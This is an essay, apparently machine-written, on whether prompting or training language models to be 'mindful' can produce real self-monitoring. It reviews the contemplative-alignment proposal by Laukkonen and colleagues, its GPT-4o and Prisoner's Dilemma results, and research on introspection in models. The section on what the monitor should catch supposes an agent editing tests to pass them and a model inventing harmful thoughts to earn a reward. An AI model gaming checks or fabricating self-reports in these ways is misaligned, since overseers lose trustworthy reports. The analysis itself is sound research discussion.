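# Whether mindful self-monitoring in AI requires introspective access that language models lack

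## Mindfulness, introspection and a language model's internal states

Mindful self-monitoring in AI is the idea that an AI system should monitor its own reasoning as it works, roughly as meditators learn to watch their minds, and correct itself when something starts to go wrong. Most of the discussion concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. The main objection is that such monitoring requires a system to have access to its own internal workings, and language models may lack that access.

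In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose building mindfulness and other Buddhist principles into AI, and they report a small pilot test with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one version, they sent the model potentially harmful requests and told it to "notice any biases or harmful impulses that arise, and gently correct course." One request in their paper comes from a user who wants psychological tricks to stop a girlfriend from leaving. A model with this instruction might reply that it noticed an impulse to suggest manipulative tactics and set it aside.

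For that sentence to be true, something in the model must have been pushing it towards manipulative tactics before it wrote the sentence. The model must also have written the sentence because of that push. If it would have written the same words without it, the report is at best a lucky guess.

### Two kinds of meta-awareness

Mindfulness here means sustained, non-judgmental attention to what is happening in one's mind and body, as trained in Buddhist and secular meditation. The word translates *sati* in Pali and *smṛti* in Sanskrit, and its meaning varies by discipline. According to *Mindfulness Components and Their Clinical Efficacy*, some accounts stress attention and others stress the ethical side of the Buddhist tradition. In *Mindful meta-awareness*, Dunne, Thompson and Schooler (2019) describe a narrower technical sense, in which *smṛti* is whatever keeps the mind from getting distracted.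 Many Buddhist accounts use a separate word, *samprajanya*, for noticing that distraction has already happened, as when a meditator who meant to follow the breath notices a daydream.

An AI system needs something like what psychologists call meta-awareness, the awareness of one's own ongoing mental processes, to catch its own harmful impulses. The *Healthy Minds Index*, a well-being questionnaire, has a similar example from everyday life, which is recognising one's anger before it leads to a reaction.

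Much of the psychology treats meta-awareness as something that comes and goes. Chin and Schooler (2009), in *Meta-Awareness*, define it as a person's explicit appraisal of the current contents of consciousness. Their main example is a reader whose eyes keep moving across the page while they daydream. The reader is conscious throughout, mostly of the daydream, but for a while does not realise that their mind has wandered. Then they suddenly notice and go back to find the last sentence they took in. Because meta-awareness is a redescription of experience, it can be delayed or inaccurate.

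Much self-regulation happens without meta-awareness. People match their voices to the noise in a room without thinking about it, which Chin and Schooler call tacit monitoring. This kind of monitoring is limited, and someone wearing headphones will shout unless they deliberately attend to their volume. Chin and Schooler compare tacit monitoring to an autopilot, and meta-awareness to the pilot who takes over when something major happens.

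Dunne and colleagues (Schooler among them) argue that the come-and-go account does not fit every style of meditation. Realising that one's mind has wandered is propositional, meaning that it is a judgment one could put into a sentence, such as "I am not paying attention!" In the Tibetan practice of Mahamudra, meditators begin by resting a little attention on an anchor such as the breath and devoting most of it to watching for distraction. Over time they let go of the anchor. The watching has to be continuous and happen without "an inward, introspective turn", since turning attention onto the mind would take it off the breath. Meditators instead have a continuing sense of how vividly, in what mood and in what posture they are attending.

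Dunne and colleagues illustrate this with two people watching a film in a cinema. One is so absorbed that they lose awareness of the theatre. The other follows the film while still aware of sitting in a seat and reacting to a screen, and never needs to think "I am in the theater". Dunne and colleagues call the second viewer's condition sustained, non-propositional meta-awareness. They class it as "knowing how" and the reader's sudden realisation as "knowing that". They propose this form of meta-awareness as a construct for research and admit that measuring it is a problem.

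Laukkonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for two kinds of self-monitoring at once. Their full instruction includes "continuous introspective awareness of internal processes", which sounds like the sustained kind, and then noticing and correcting particular impulses, which is the momentary kind. A written report is always a proposition, so a transcript can directly show only the momentary kind, or an imitation of it.

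### Introspection and its imitations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) lists minimal conditions for introspection that few philosophers would reject. The process must aim at knowledge of one's own mental states only, and those states must be current or have only just passed. Someone who learns that they are angry by seeing their face in a mirror has not introspected. Philosophers disagree about whether the process must also be direct, whether it must detect a state that already existed, and whether it takes effort.

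A less demanding notion of introspection is enough for language models. In this sense, introspection is learning about one's own internal states through a process that depends on those states and not only on outward evidence. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a similar definition, in which a self-report (any statement a person or model makes about its own states or processes) is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report.

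The causal link matters because a self-report can easily be accurate without it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, observes that a model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design) merely because it learned to in training, without inspecting its internal states.

A speaker can also confabulate, giving a sincere-sounding self-report that is made up to fit the situation and not derived from the state it describes. The classic human cases come from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shoppers explained why they had chosen a pair of stockings and seemed unaware that its position had influenced them. They denied the influence even when the researchers suggested it. Language models are well equipped to do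 the same because their training text is full of people introspecting, which Lindsey calls "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents".

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions that a self-report must meet to count as introspection in a strong sense rather than an imitation of it.

**Privileged access** is information about a system's states that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs does not have. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the example of hunger. A hungry person knows it without checking, while others have to infer it from that person's face, words or physiological measurements. They also cite work by Song and colleagues on a case where a model only appears to have such access. After writing a sentence, a model can sometimes correctly name its own temperature, the setting that controls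 how random its word choices are. But when Song and colleagues asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low temperature. The reports followed the style of the text, and a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as accurately.

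The same suspicion applies to the imagined report of a manipulative impulse. Anyone who had read the user's request could guess that an obliging assistant might feel inclined to supply the tricks.

**Second-order representation** is a representation about another representation in the same system, such as "my answer was a guess". Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access without it is not enough for introspection, because a language model does everything by computing over its internal states. A model that labels a sentence as positive is reading its own internal states, but nobody considers this introspection, because the label is about the sentence. A crude alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be reliable and respond to something no outsider sees, but it still would not be monitoring the state as such. They compare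 introspection to a "reflective" program, which can use the values in its memory as an ordinary program does, but can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

Lindsey makes the same point with an example about self-reports. If a model is asked what it is thinking about while it is being stimulated in a way that biases it towards the word "love", it may begin with "I am thinking about", because that fits the question, and then finish with "love" because of the bias. The report is true, but nothing in the model registered a thought about love until it had produced the word.

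Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all four. The report must be accurate. It must be grounded, so that a different internal state would have produced a different report. The influence must be internal, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written. Finally, the report must come from a representation of the state itself. A report can be both grounded and internal without showing privileged access. A model that processes a furious email may report a representation of anger through an entirely internal route, but any human reader of the email would have guessed the same.

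Second-order representation is the much harder condition to test. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it, and Singh and colleagues have no direct test either, partly because researchers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

### How an earlier state can reach a later sentence

Whether a model could meet either condition depends partly on how it computes. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds it back into the model, repeating the cycle until the answer is complete. *Notes on Transformer Consciousness*, a forum post, describes this process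 as a grid of layers and token positions. In each layer, a component called attention lets the newest position use information from all the previous ones.

When a model writes that it noticed an impulse, something earlier in its processing could have shaped the sentence by two routes.

One way a language model can access its earlier internal states is through stored activations. Attention reads values that the model computed at earlier positions, which the software keeps in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. These values can carry far more information than the visible words, including traces of continuations that the model never wrote. However, as *information flow in transformers* explains, each value is available only to some later operations. Information passes from a given layer to higher layers, at the same position or later ones, and never directly back down. Information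 that forms only in the top layer can therefore affect the next position only by helping to pick the token.

The other way a model can learn a fair amount about itself is from the text it has already written, which it processes like any other input. Lindsey mentions a model that detects that someone has jailbroken it (tricked it out of its safety training) because its earlier replies look strange, and grants that this is useful. But an outsider can read the same replies, so the text by itself gives a model no privileged access. The text also leaves out a lot of information. If a model gave some probability to a manipulative opening but the software happened to sample a harmless one, the text contains only the harmless one.

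A model can normally draw on both the text and its stored activations, and a transcript does not reveal which of them carried the information. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the stored activations by fixing the wording of the first exchange of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model. While the model processed that exchange, they added the activation pattern for a concept, such as death or music, to its middle layers. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The text was the same with or without the injection, so any difference in the answer had to come through the stored activations. The difference was large under some prompts. Stored activations can therefore carry this information in practice, at least about a disturbance that experimenters introduced. Pearson-Vogel and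 colleagues do not claim that the model had a second-order representation of what had happened to it.

### The objection

In its barest form, the objection to mindful self-monitoring in language models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mindful monitoring needs introspective access to one's own ongoing states.
2. Language models lack that access.
3. Therefore, instructing a language model to be mindful yields only talk of monitoring.

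Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, may sound introspective but remain "a purely token-driven simulation".

The claim that mindful self-monitoring requires introspective access is partly conceptual, and it is hard to reconcile with the Mahamudra meditator, who monitors without turning inward. Whether language models lack that access is an empirical question, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results on privileged access so far as mixed.

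Even if this conclusion is correct, the instruction may well improve a model's answer through the text alone, because a paragraph the model has just written about harmful impulses becomes part of its input. The objection also doesn't depend on consciousness. A model could have information about its own states and never use it to correct anything, or use it well without being aware of anything in the way a meditator is.

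## The proposal to build mindful self-monitoring into AI

The instruction to GPT-4o was a first trial of a larger plan. Laukkonen and colleagues, who later retitled their paper *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, want to build mindfulness into AI systems so that they monitor their own reasoning without being prompted.

Most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, operates from outside the system, by writing rules for it, rating its answers or inspecting its workings. Laukkonen and colleagues expect these methods to fail once a system is far more capable than its overseers, who would then be like a chess novice facing a grandmaster. They would rather give the system dispositions from Buddhism that hold up without supervision. Besides mindfulness, they choose emptiness (treating every belief and goal as provisional), non-duality (not drawing a hard line between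 oneself and others) and boundless care (a commitment to relieving the suffering of all beings).

### What the monitor should catch

A system trained towards one objective can develop other goals that its designers may not want. Researchers call this the problem of inner alignment. Under the proposal, a mindful system would notice new subgoals as they form, check them against its ethical constraints and correct them before acting on them. It would do the same with biases and harmful impulses.

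Laukkonen and colleagues also want the monitor to detect a narrowing of perspective, which they call "capture". Their example is a climber so set on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured climber and tells himself it was necessary. There is nothing wrong with his goal, but it has stopped him from considering anything else. A monitor that tracked only his progress would miss this, so they want one that also checks whether a goal has crowded out the alternatives.

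Something similar could happen to an AI agent asked to fix a program until it passes its tests. Suppose the agent finds that it can edit the tests. It could then increase the number of tests passed without fixing the program. A mindful monitor would have to detect, before the agent made the edit, that passing the tests had replaced fixing the program as the goal.

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that having a model reason more carefully is not enough, because reasoning can serve a bias as easily as expose it. They compare the Buddhist idea of ignorance (*avidyā*) with what psychologists call denial and moral disengagement. In each case, a mind hides some of the evidence from itself and then reasons its way to the conclusion it wanted. A model might do the same in a long chain of thought, so something has to monitor its reasoning.

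A monitor inside the same system could share the system's biases. Laukkonen and colleagues think research on introspection in language models has neglected the non-attached quality of mindfulness, and that this quality may be crucial for introspection to be objective rather than confabulated. They don't explain why, but their remarks on self-deception suggest it is because someone with no stake in the answer has less motive to invent a flattering one.

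Detachment would help only where there is a motive to confabulate. The shoppers who misexplained their choice of stockings had very little at stake. They probably got the cause wrong because they had no information about it, and a calmer attitude would not have supplied any. It might usefully have made them slower to deny the influence when the researchers suggested it. But a language model without access to a state can't report that state correctly just by being detached, though it could learn to say that it doesn't know.

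### The three-level model

To make the idea more concrete, Laukkonen and colleagues adopt a 2021 model of meta-awareness by Sandved-Smith and colleagues. It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain or machine keeps a model of what causes its observations and uses that model to predict and act. Because the system can't observe those causes directly, it has to infer them from evidence and determine how much to trust each kind of evidence. This degree of trust is called *precision*.

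The model has three levels, which Laukkonen and colleagues combine in one joint probability. Grouped by level, and with *p*(*o*, *s*, *u*) as shorthand for the probability of everything in the model together, it comes to:

$$
\begin{aligned}
p(o,s,u) = {} & p(u^{(1)})\;p(s^{(1)}\mid u^{(1)})\;p(o^{(1)}\mid s^{(1)},\gamma^{(1)}) && \text{(perception)} \\
& \times p(u^{(2)})\;p(s^{(2)}\mid u^{(2)})\;p(o^{(2)}\mid s^{(2)},\gamma^{(2)}) && \text{(attention)} \\
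& \times p(s^{(3)})\;p(o^{(3)}\mid s^{(3)}) && \text{(meta-awareness)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each *s* is a hidden state the system must infer, and each *o* is the evidence for it. The two *u* terms are courses of action, one outward (such as moving the eyes) and one mental (such as redirecting attention). The two *γ* terms are precisions, which connect the levels.

| Level | What the system infers | From what evidence | What the level adjusts |
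|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The state of the world, *s*⁽¹⁾ | Sensory observations, *o*⁽¹⁾ | Nothing below it |
| Attention | Where attention is, *s*⁽²⁾ | Observations about attention, *o*⁽²⁾ | Trust in the senses, *γ*⁽¹⁾ |
| Meta-awareness | Whether it is keeping track of attention, *s*⁽³⁾ | Observations about meta-awareness, *o*⁽³⁾ | Trust in observations about attention, *γ*⁽²⁾ |

A meditator following the breath illustrates one cycle. At first attention is on the breath, so *γ*⁽¹⁾ is high and each sensation of breathing is weighted heavily. Then attention drifts to a daydream. The sensations still arrive, but *γ*⁽¹⁾ has fallen and they barely register. Signs of the drift appear at the second level. For example, the meditator may have lost count of the breaths. What happens next depends on *γ*⁽²⁾, which the third level sets.

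Made-up numbers can illustrate the effect of precision. Suppose the meditator is 90% confident that attention is still on the breath, and that losing count is nine times as likely if it has wandered. If the meditator loses count and fully trusts this evidence, the probability of having wandered rises from 10% to 50%. If precision acts as an exponent on that factor of nine and is reduced to a tenth, the factor shrinks to about 1.25. The same evidence then raises the probability to only about 12%, and the meditator goes on daydreaming.

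If meta-awareness is strong, the meditator infers that attention has wandered and chooses the mental action of returning to the breath. As attention returns, *γ*⁽¹⁾ rises and the sensations are given more weight again. The equation covers a single moment, so a system would have to make this inference repeatedly to produce the cycle.

Laukkonen and colleagues hope that an AI system could guard its goals much as a meditator notices an unwholesome thought and returns to the breath. If a rogue subgoal arose, the system's top level could detect an anomaly and redirect the system before it acted.

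The model does not directly support this use, because none of its variables represents a goal. It describes a system that monitors its attention, and someone would still have to work out how to represent a subgoal as a hidden state and what would count as evidence for it. "Attention" here means how much weight the system gives to its senses, not the transformer component of the same name.

The bigger difficulty for the question of introspection is that the model's designers assumed access from the start, by including observations about attention, *o*⁽²⁾, and meta-awareness, *o*⁽³⁾. An engineer who built a system this way would give it a channel of information about its own states. That may well be possible, and it would answer the objection for that system. But it would not show whether GPT-4o, which nobody built this way, has such a channel.

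Laukkonen and colleagues also sketch a more ambitious proposal, which they call *epistemic depth*. The three-level model tracks only attention. A system with epistemic depth would also model how all its layers interact, and would use that model to decide which layers to trust and to reorganise them when necessary. This would be better suited to catching a subgoal that could arise anywhere. The idea comes from a theory of consciousness that Laukkonen helped develop, and it requires even more access to internal states than the three-level model does.

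### Three ways to build it

The most direct route is a monitoring module, which Laukkonen and colleagues imagine as a component that continuously observes the system's internal processes, detects new subgoals and biases, and feeds corrections back. Ideally the module would belong to a system built on active inference from the ground up, but they concede that applied active inference is a young field and that a full move to it may be premature. For existing language models they suggest smaller additions, such as a pause before an AI agent uses a tool, during which the model writes out what the action would mean for everyone it might affect.

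A second approach uses Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, then trains on the results. Laukkonen and colleagues would add principles about mindfulness, including a routine they call "Pause-Check-Correct-Proceed". One of their sample clauses tells the model to watch how it interprets the constitution and correct itself when its reading becomes rigid. A classifier, a separate program that checks the model's output, would flag reasoning with unexamined leaps or no introspective step. The researchers worry that a model might comply with such a constitution superficially and miss its point.

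The GitHub account that hosts the pilot's code also hosts a similar project, *Contemplative Constitutional AI*. As aelwood describes it, an open model such as Qwen answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, then criticises its answer in light of a contemplative principle and writes a revision. Training pushes the model towards the revision and away from the original. The 1,290 prompts and four principles produce 5,160 pairs of answers for training. aelwood describes the method and the planned tests but reports no results.

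The proposal treats mindfulness as self-monitoring, but in this project's summary of its constitution it is a quality of the model's responses, which should "encourage present-moment clarity". A model could write such a response without monitoring anything.

The third route is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. Laukkonen and colleagues propose rewarding steps in a chain of thought that notice and correct a bias or a misaligned subgoal, in the hope that the model learns to pause and correct itself by habit. They admit that it is hard to design rewards that capture genuine self-monitoring. A model rewarded for catching harmful thoughts could earn the reward by making up a harmful thought to catch.

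Of the three, only the module would read internal states by design. The constitution and the rewards work on text. They could still help with introspection, since training on text changes the whole network and could in principle teach it to use information its activations carry. But neither method tests whether that has happened, and a model that had only learned to write in a mindful style could do just as well on both.

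### The evidence behind the proposal, and its concessions

Laukkonen and colleagues cite two findings as signs that language models already have the beginnings of mindfulness. In the first, Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can predict their own responses better than an outside observer can, which would imply some privileged access. In the second, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero stopped partway through a mathematics problem and reconsidered its approach. Laukkonen and colleagues attribute the pause to an internal conflict signal and say that it resembles mindful self-monitoring. Even on their reading, neither case involves a model noticing and dropping a harmful subgoal.

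Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge fairly openly that contemplative insights come from human experience, and that a sceptic may doubt a system without experience could have them. They reply that functional analogues may be enough, since a system that held its goals loosely and corrected itself in the right way could be safer even if it had no subjective experience. They describe this as enlightened action that may lack the felt quality of enlightenment.

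This is a good reply to the objection that mindfulness requires consciousness, but it doesn't help much with the objection from introspective access. A thermostat is a functional analogue of a person who feels cold and turns up the heating, but it still needs a thermometer. Similarly, a functional analogue of self-monitoring needs some information about what it monitors.

Laukkonen and colleagues also sometimes depart from the functional view. In more speculative passages they suggest that mindfulness might contain the seeds of true self-awareness, and in a footnote they raise the possibility that a truly aligned AI would need to have experiences.

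Besides raising the worry about token-driven simulation, Laukkonen and colleagues warn that people risk projecting selves and desires onto systems that "fundamentally lack stable internal states". If language models did lack such states, they would have little to monitor when instructed to be mindful. Perhaps Laukkonen and colleagues mean only that models lack anything like a lasting human self, since Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning both presuppose that a model can learn to monitor something.

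### The pilot with GPT-4o

The main test of the mindfulness principle used AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts that invite harmful answers on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm, hate speech and defamation. Laukkonen and colleagues ran 100 of these prompts through GPT-4o under seven conditions. They added nothing to the prompts in the standard condition, instructions based on a single idea in five others, and instructions combining all four principles in the last. GPT-4o also scored each answer out of 100.

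| Added instructions | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 59.4 | 17.0 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 14.5 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 15.3 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 14.8 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 15.7 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 14.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 14.9 |

"Prior relaxation" is a variant of emptiness in which the model first writes out its possible biases and then answers with those notes in its context. Every condition except emptiness scored significantly higher than the standard condition.

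Laukkonen and colleagues give an effect size only for the combined instructions, but the table allows one for mindfulness. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d=\frac{69.38-59.42}{\sqrt{(14.83^2+17.04^2)/2}}=\frac{9.96}{15.97}\approx 0.62$$

This is conventionally considered a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random answer from the mindfulness condition would outscore a random answer from the standard condition about two times in three. So the instruction changed GPT-4o's answers in a way the judge preferred.

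The score doesn't show whether GPT-4o monitored itself, because the judge saw only the user's request and the final answer. GPT-4o could have noticed an impulse to supply manipulative tactics and set it aside, or it could have had no such impulse and written a gentler answer just because the instructions mentioned compassion. The two answers could be word for word the same, and they would get the same score. Laukkonen and colleagues also point out that benchmarks in general, including AILuminate, mostly measure outward behaviour and not internal processes such as self-monitoring.

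The scoring also favored a contemplative style. Harmfulness made up 20% of the score, clarity of refusal 15%, handling of bias 15% and acknowledgment of uncertainty 10%. The other 40% went to depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance. The judge had instructions to look for deep philosophical understanding and to prefer answers that showed it over simple refusals.

In one published example, a user who hasn't studied for a test asks for help with cheating. In the standard condition, GPT-4o replies in one sentence that it can't assist, which is perfectly safe. With the boundless care instructions, it sympathises with the user's stress and suggests talking to the teacher, studying the most important concepts and being kind to oneself. Many people would prefer the second answer, but it isn't clearly safer, and it offers no evidence of introspection.

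If the overall scores follow the stated weights, a gain of 25 points on the three humanistic criteria would account for the whole mindfulness effect, even with no change in harmfulness, refusals, bias or uncertainty. Laukkonen and colleagues don't break the mindfulness result down by criterion, so we can't tell from the averages how much of it came from safety. For the fine-tuning project, aelwood plans a stricter version of the AILuminate scoring that drops wisdom, empathy and guidance and gives their weight to the other four criteria.

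The pilot had no control prompt either. The mindfulness condition had more than 80 words of instructions, while the standard condition had none. Any instructions of that length might make a model more careful, particularly if they mention "harmful impulses", which suggests something is wrong with the request. A fairer comparison would have used instructions of similar length that told GPT-4o to be careful and compassionate without telling it to observe itself.

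The boundless care condition is close to that control, because its instructions concern other people's suffering and don't include monitoring the model's internal processes. It scored about two points higher than mindfulness. That difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no evidence that the introspective part of the mindfulness instructions had a separate effect.

Laukkonen and colleagues present the pilot as a first demonstration that contemplative prompts can improve a model's answers, and the prompts did improve answers on the measure the team chose. A developer who wants kinder refusals might still find the instructions useful.

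### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The later version of Laukkonen and colleagues' paper adds a second experiment, in which GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller OpenAI model, played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The model played ten-round games against opponents that always cooperated, sometimes cooperated or always defected, with 50 games for each combination of prompt and opponent.

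Most of the contemplative prompts made the model cooperate much more, even with an opponent that always defected. Boundless care and non-duality had the largest effects. The model also cooperated more under the mindfulness and emptiness prompts, but more cautiously. In the abstract, Laukkonen and colleagues report an effect of *d* > 7 on cooperation and joint reward.

A *d* of 7 would be almost unheard of in a study of human behaviour. It is less surprising here because *d* measures a difference relative to the spread of the results, and one model playing the same game repeatedly with the same prompt tends to behave very consistently. For example, in a small replication, *Contemplative Agent Rules*, shimo4228 followed the same general procedure with the openly available Qwen 3.5 9B, playing only two games per condition. Against an opponent that always defected, the model cooperated in 1 round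 out of 20 without a prompt and in 19 out of 20 with the combined contemplative prompt, giving a *d* of 12.73. Two games are far too few to establish much, and shimo4228 calls the results exploratory.

Laukkonen and colleagues also report that most of the prompts improved the players' joint reward, and interpret this as a sign that the model became more prosocial without becoming naive. Joint reward is a poor test of naivety. Under the usual payoffs, each player gets 1 point if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating with someone who always defects therefore raises the joint total from 2 points to 5, all of which go to the defector.

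The same developer, Shimo, gives an example of this in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, which tested a shorter four-principle prompt on three models. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six opponents. With the prompt, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in 19 of its 20 rounds against an opponent that always defected, and lost 96 points to 1. Their joint score was 97, up from 43 without the prompt.

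Across all six opponents, the prompt raised Qwen 2.5's cooperation from 52.5% to 99.2%. The effect was much smaller for Qwen 3.5 9B, which went from 61.7% to 70.0%, and GPT-4o-mini, which went from 75.0% to 87.5%. Shimo concludes that more intelligent models resist such instructions. But each model played each opponent only once per condition, and the prompt's wording seems to matter a lot. Qwen 3.5 cooperated 91.7% of the time with the original wording from Laukkonen and colleagues, compared with 68.3% with the developer's own wording and 62.5% with no prompt. That model's weak result may be due more to the prompt than to the model's intelligence.

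Generalising from any of these models would be risky. Affonso (2026) compared 25 language models across 38 games and found that their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best predictor of how much a model cooperated was the company that made it. A prompt that greatly changes one model's play may have little room to change another's.

Cooperation is very weak evidence of self-monitoring. Telling a model that there is no fundamental separation between itself and others is a strong hint to cooperate. The mindfulness prompt gives a weaker hint, and its smaller effect fits that explanation. Attributing the effect to introspection would require evidence that the model had detected an inclination to defect and overridden it, which its choices alone can't provide. Laukkonen and colleagues note that the model's explanations of its moves echoed the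 contemplative framing, but a model that had just read that framing would be expected to echo it whether or not its explanations were true.

### Other mindfulness prompts

Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest detecting prompts that raise a language model's reported "anxiety" and then adding mindfulness exercises to lower it, an idea they take from 2025 work by Ben-Zion and colleagues. The outcome here is at least a self-report, whereas the other experiments measured only answers and moves.

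A model's report of anxiety could reflect the text it has just processed rather than its internal state. The model may describe itself as anxious after a distressing passage because that suits the conversation, and as calm after a calming exercise for the same reason. Song and colleagues found this pattern in models' reports of their own temperature. To rule it out here, researchers would have to show that the reports of anxiety drew on privileged access.

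Systematic testing of mindfulness prompts is still at an early stage. Sprigler, Bogard and colleagues are building software that would let researchers try the same prompts on many models and benchmarks, beginning with mental health (*Toward Contemplative LLM*, 2026). They point out that new models can make earlier findings obsolete almost immediately. When they described the software, it could already compare models across benchmarks, but the component for contemplative prompts was still under development.

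## Whether meta-awareness requires access to one's own states

The objection to mindful self-monitoring in AI assumes that such monitoring requires introspective access to one's own ongoing states. Whether that is true depends on what meta-awareness is and how anyone comes to know their own mind.

### Feeling, knowing and controlling

Someone who gets angry while arguing with a friend could be aware of their anger in several ways. They may have a background sense of being heated, without putting it into words. They may know that they are angry and be able to say so. Or the anger may lead them to lower their voice, whether or not they could explain why. These usually occur together in people, but a system would need different abilities for each.

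Meta-awareness as *felt experience* requires consciousness. Dunne and colleagues partly mean it in this sense, because they locate it in the "phenomenal character" of an experience, or what the experience is like for the person having it. A system with no experiences couldn't be aware of itself in this way, however much information it had about its own workings. Philosophers disagree about whether this felt awareness also requires a process that monitors the mind. Some, including David Armstrong and William Lycan, think all conscious experience depends on such a process.

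Meta-awareness, understood as *knowledge*, requires a true judgment about one's own state, reached by a reliable method. The method doesn't have to be internal, so seeing one's own scowl in a mirror would be enough.

Meta-awareness as *control* requires only that the state affects something that adjusts behavior. Dunne and colleagues discuss a view of this kind from the philosopher Joëlle Proust, who thinks that people keep track of mental tasks partly through "noetic feelings", such as the feeling that a word is on the tip of one's tongue. Someone with that feeling has a reason to keep searching for the word instead of looking it up. According to Proust, these feelings come from an unconscious process that tracks how the task is going, and they don't depend on the ability to represent mental states as mental states.

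For alignment, control matters most. Knowing about its harmful subgoals would not make a system safer if it pursued them anyway. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* quotes a definition by Kammerer and Frankish that connects self-knowledge to control. On their account, a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information "for online behavioural control". This ability is close to what Laukkonen and colleagues want from a mindful AI, and the definition leaves open whether the system feels anything.

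### Theories with an inner monitor

Singh and colleagues divide theories of introspection into two families. In the first, a mind knows its own states by representing them. In the second, it knows them indirectly, by interpreting itself or by thinking about the world. The premise that meta-awareness requires access to one's own states is much more plausible under the first family than under the second.

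The oldest theory in the first family treats introspection as an inner sense. John Locke thought it was enough like perception to be called "internal Sense". In Armstrong's modern version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, introspection is a "self-scanning process in the brain" that is quick, simple and more or less continuous. He insists that the scan is separate from the state it detects, so being in pain is a different event from being aware of it. Lycan defends a similar view but concedes that introspection differs from the ordinary senses in some ways. For example, seeing red has a distinctive look, but introspecting that experience doesn't seem to add a further look of its own.

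If this is how meta-awareness works, the premise is true. The theory is also a fairly good description of the monitoring module that Laukkonen and colleagues imagine. But because the scan is separate from its target, it can, like any detector, miss a state that is there or report one that isn't.

David Rosenthal replaces the inner sense with a higher-order thought. On his theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that they are in that state, and they introspect when they become conscious of that thought as well. So the premise holds on Rosenthal's theory too, because the theory requires second-order representation. But that representation can be inaccurate, since a person can think "I am angry" without being angry. A language model that formed higher-order thoughts unconnected to its actual states would meet the theory's requirement but lack the information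 it needs to monitor itself.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich picture the mind as having a "belief box" and a "desire box", which hold representations of what a person believes and wants. They propose that a simple Monitoring Mechanism copies a representation from one of these boxes, puts "I believe that" or "I desire that" in front of it, and places the result in the belief box. If the desire box contains "my father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday", the mechanism produces the belief "I desire that my father flies to Hong Kong on Sunday". Nichols and Stich think people also work out their own states by using general theories about minds. They argue that either ability, monitoring one's own mind or reasoning about minds, can be impaired without the other, since autistic people often do poorly on tests of reasoning about other minds but can describe their own. They think the reverse is true of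 people with schizophrenia.

Alvin Goldman objects that Nichols and Stich don't explain how their seemingly simple mechanism recognises which kind of state it is copying. A state is a desire rather than a belief because of its role in the mind, such as what tends to cause it and what it leads the person to do. A device that only copies contents can't detect that role. Goldman also asks how it could distinguish a strong desire from a weak one.

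Both problems would arise in a language model. Suppose a monitor found a representation of manipulation in GPT-4o's activations while the model answered the user who wanted to stop a girlfriend from leaving. GPT-4o would need to represent manipulation to understand the request, and it might also represent it as something to avoid. To report a harmful impulse correctly, the monitor would need access to more than the representation's content. It would have to determine that the representation was pushing the answer towards manipulation, and ideally how strongly.

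### Theories without one

Peter Carruthers argues that we have no special access to our own beliefs and desires, and that we learn about them by interpreting ourselves with much the same abilities we use to interpret other people. He makes an exception for inner speech and mental imagery, which he thinks we can introspect, so a person has some private evidence to interpret. The psychologist Alison Gopnik defends a related view, partly because children seem to become able to attribute false beliefs to themselves at about the same age as to others. She explains the impression of direct access as an "illusion of expertise". A chess master seems to see directly that a move is strong, because the reasoning behind that judgment is too practised to notice.

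On Carruthers's theory, a person can recognize a harmful desire without detecting it directly. They might notice that they keep rehearsing a cutting remark and conclude that they want to hurt someone. This weakens the premise that monitoring requires direct access to one's own states, because it would require only evidence about the desire, which can come from its effects.

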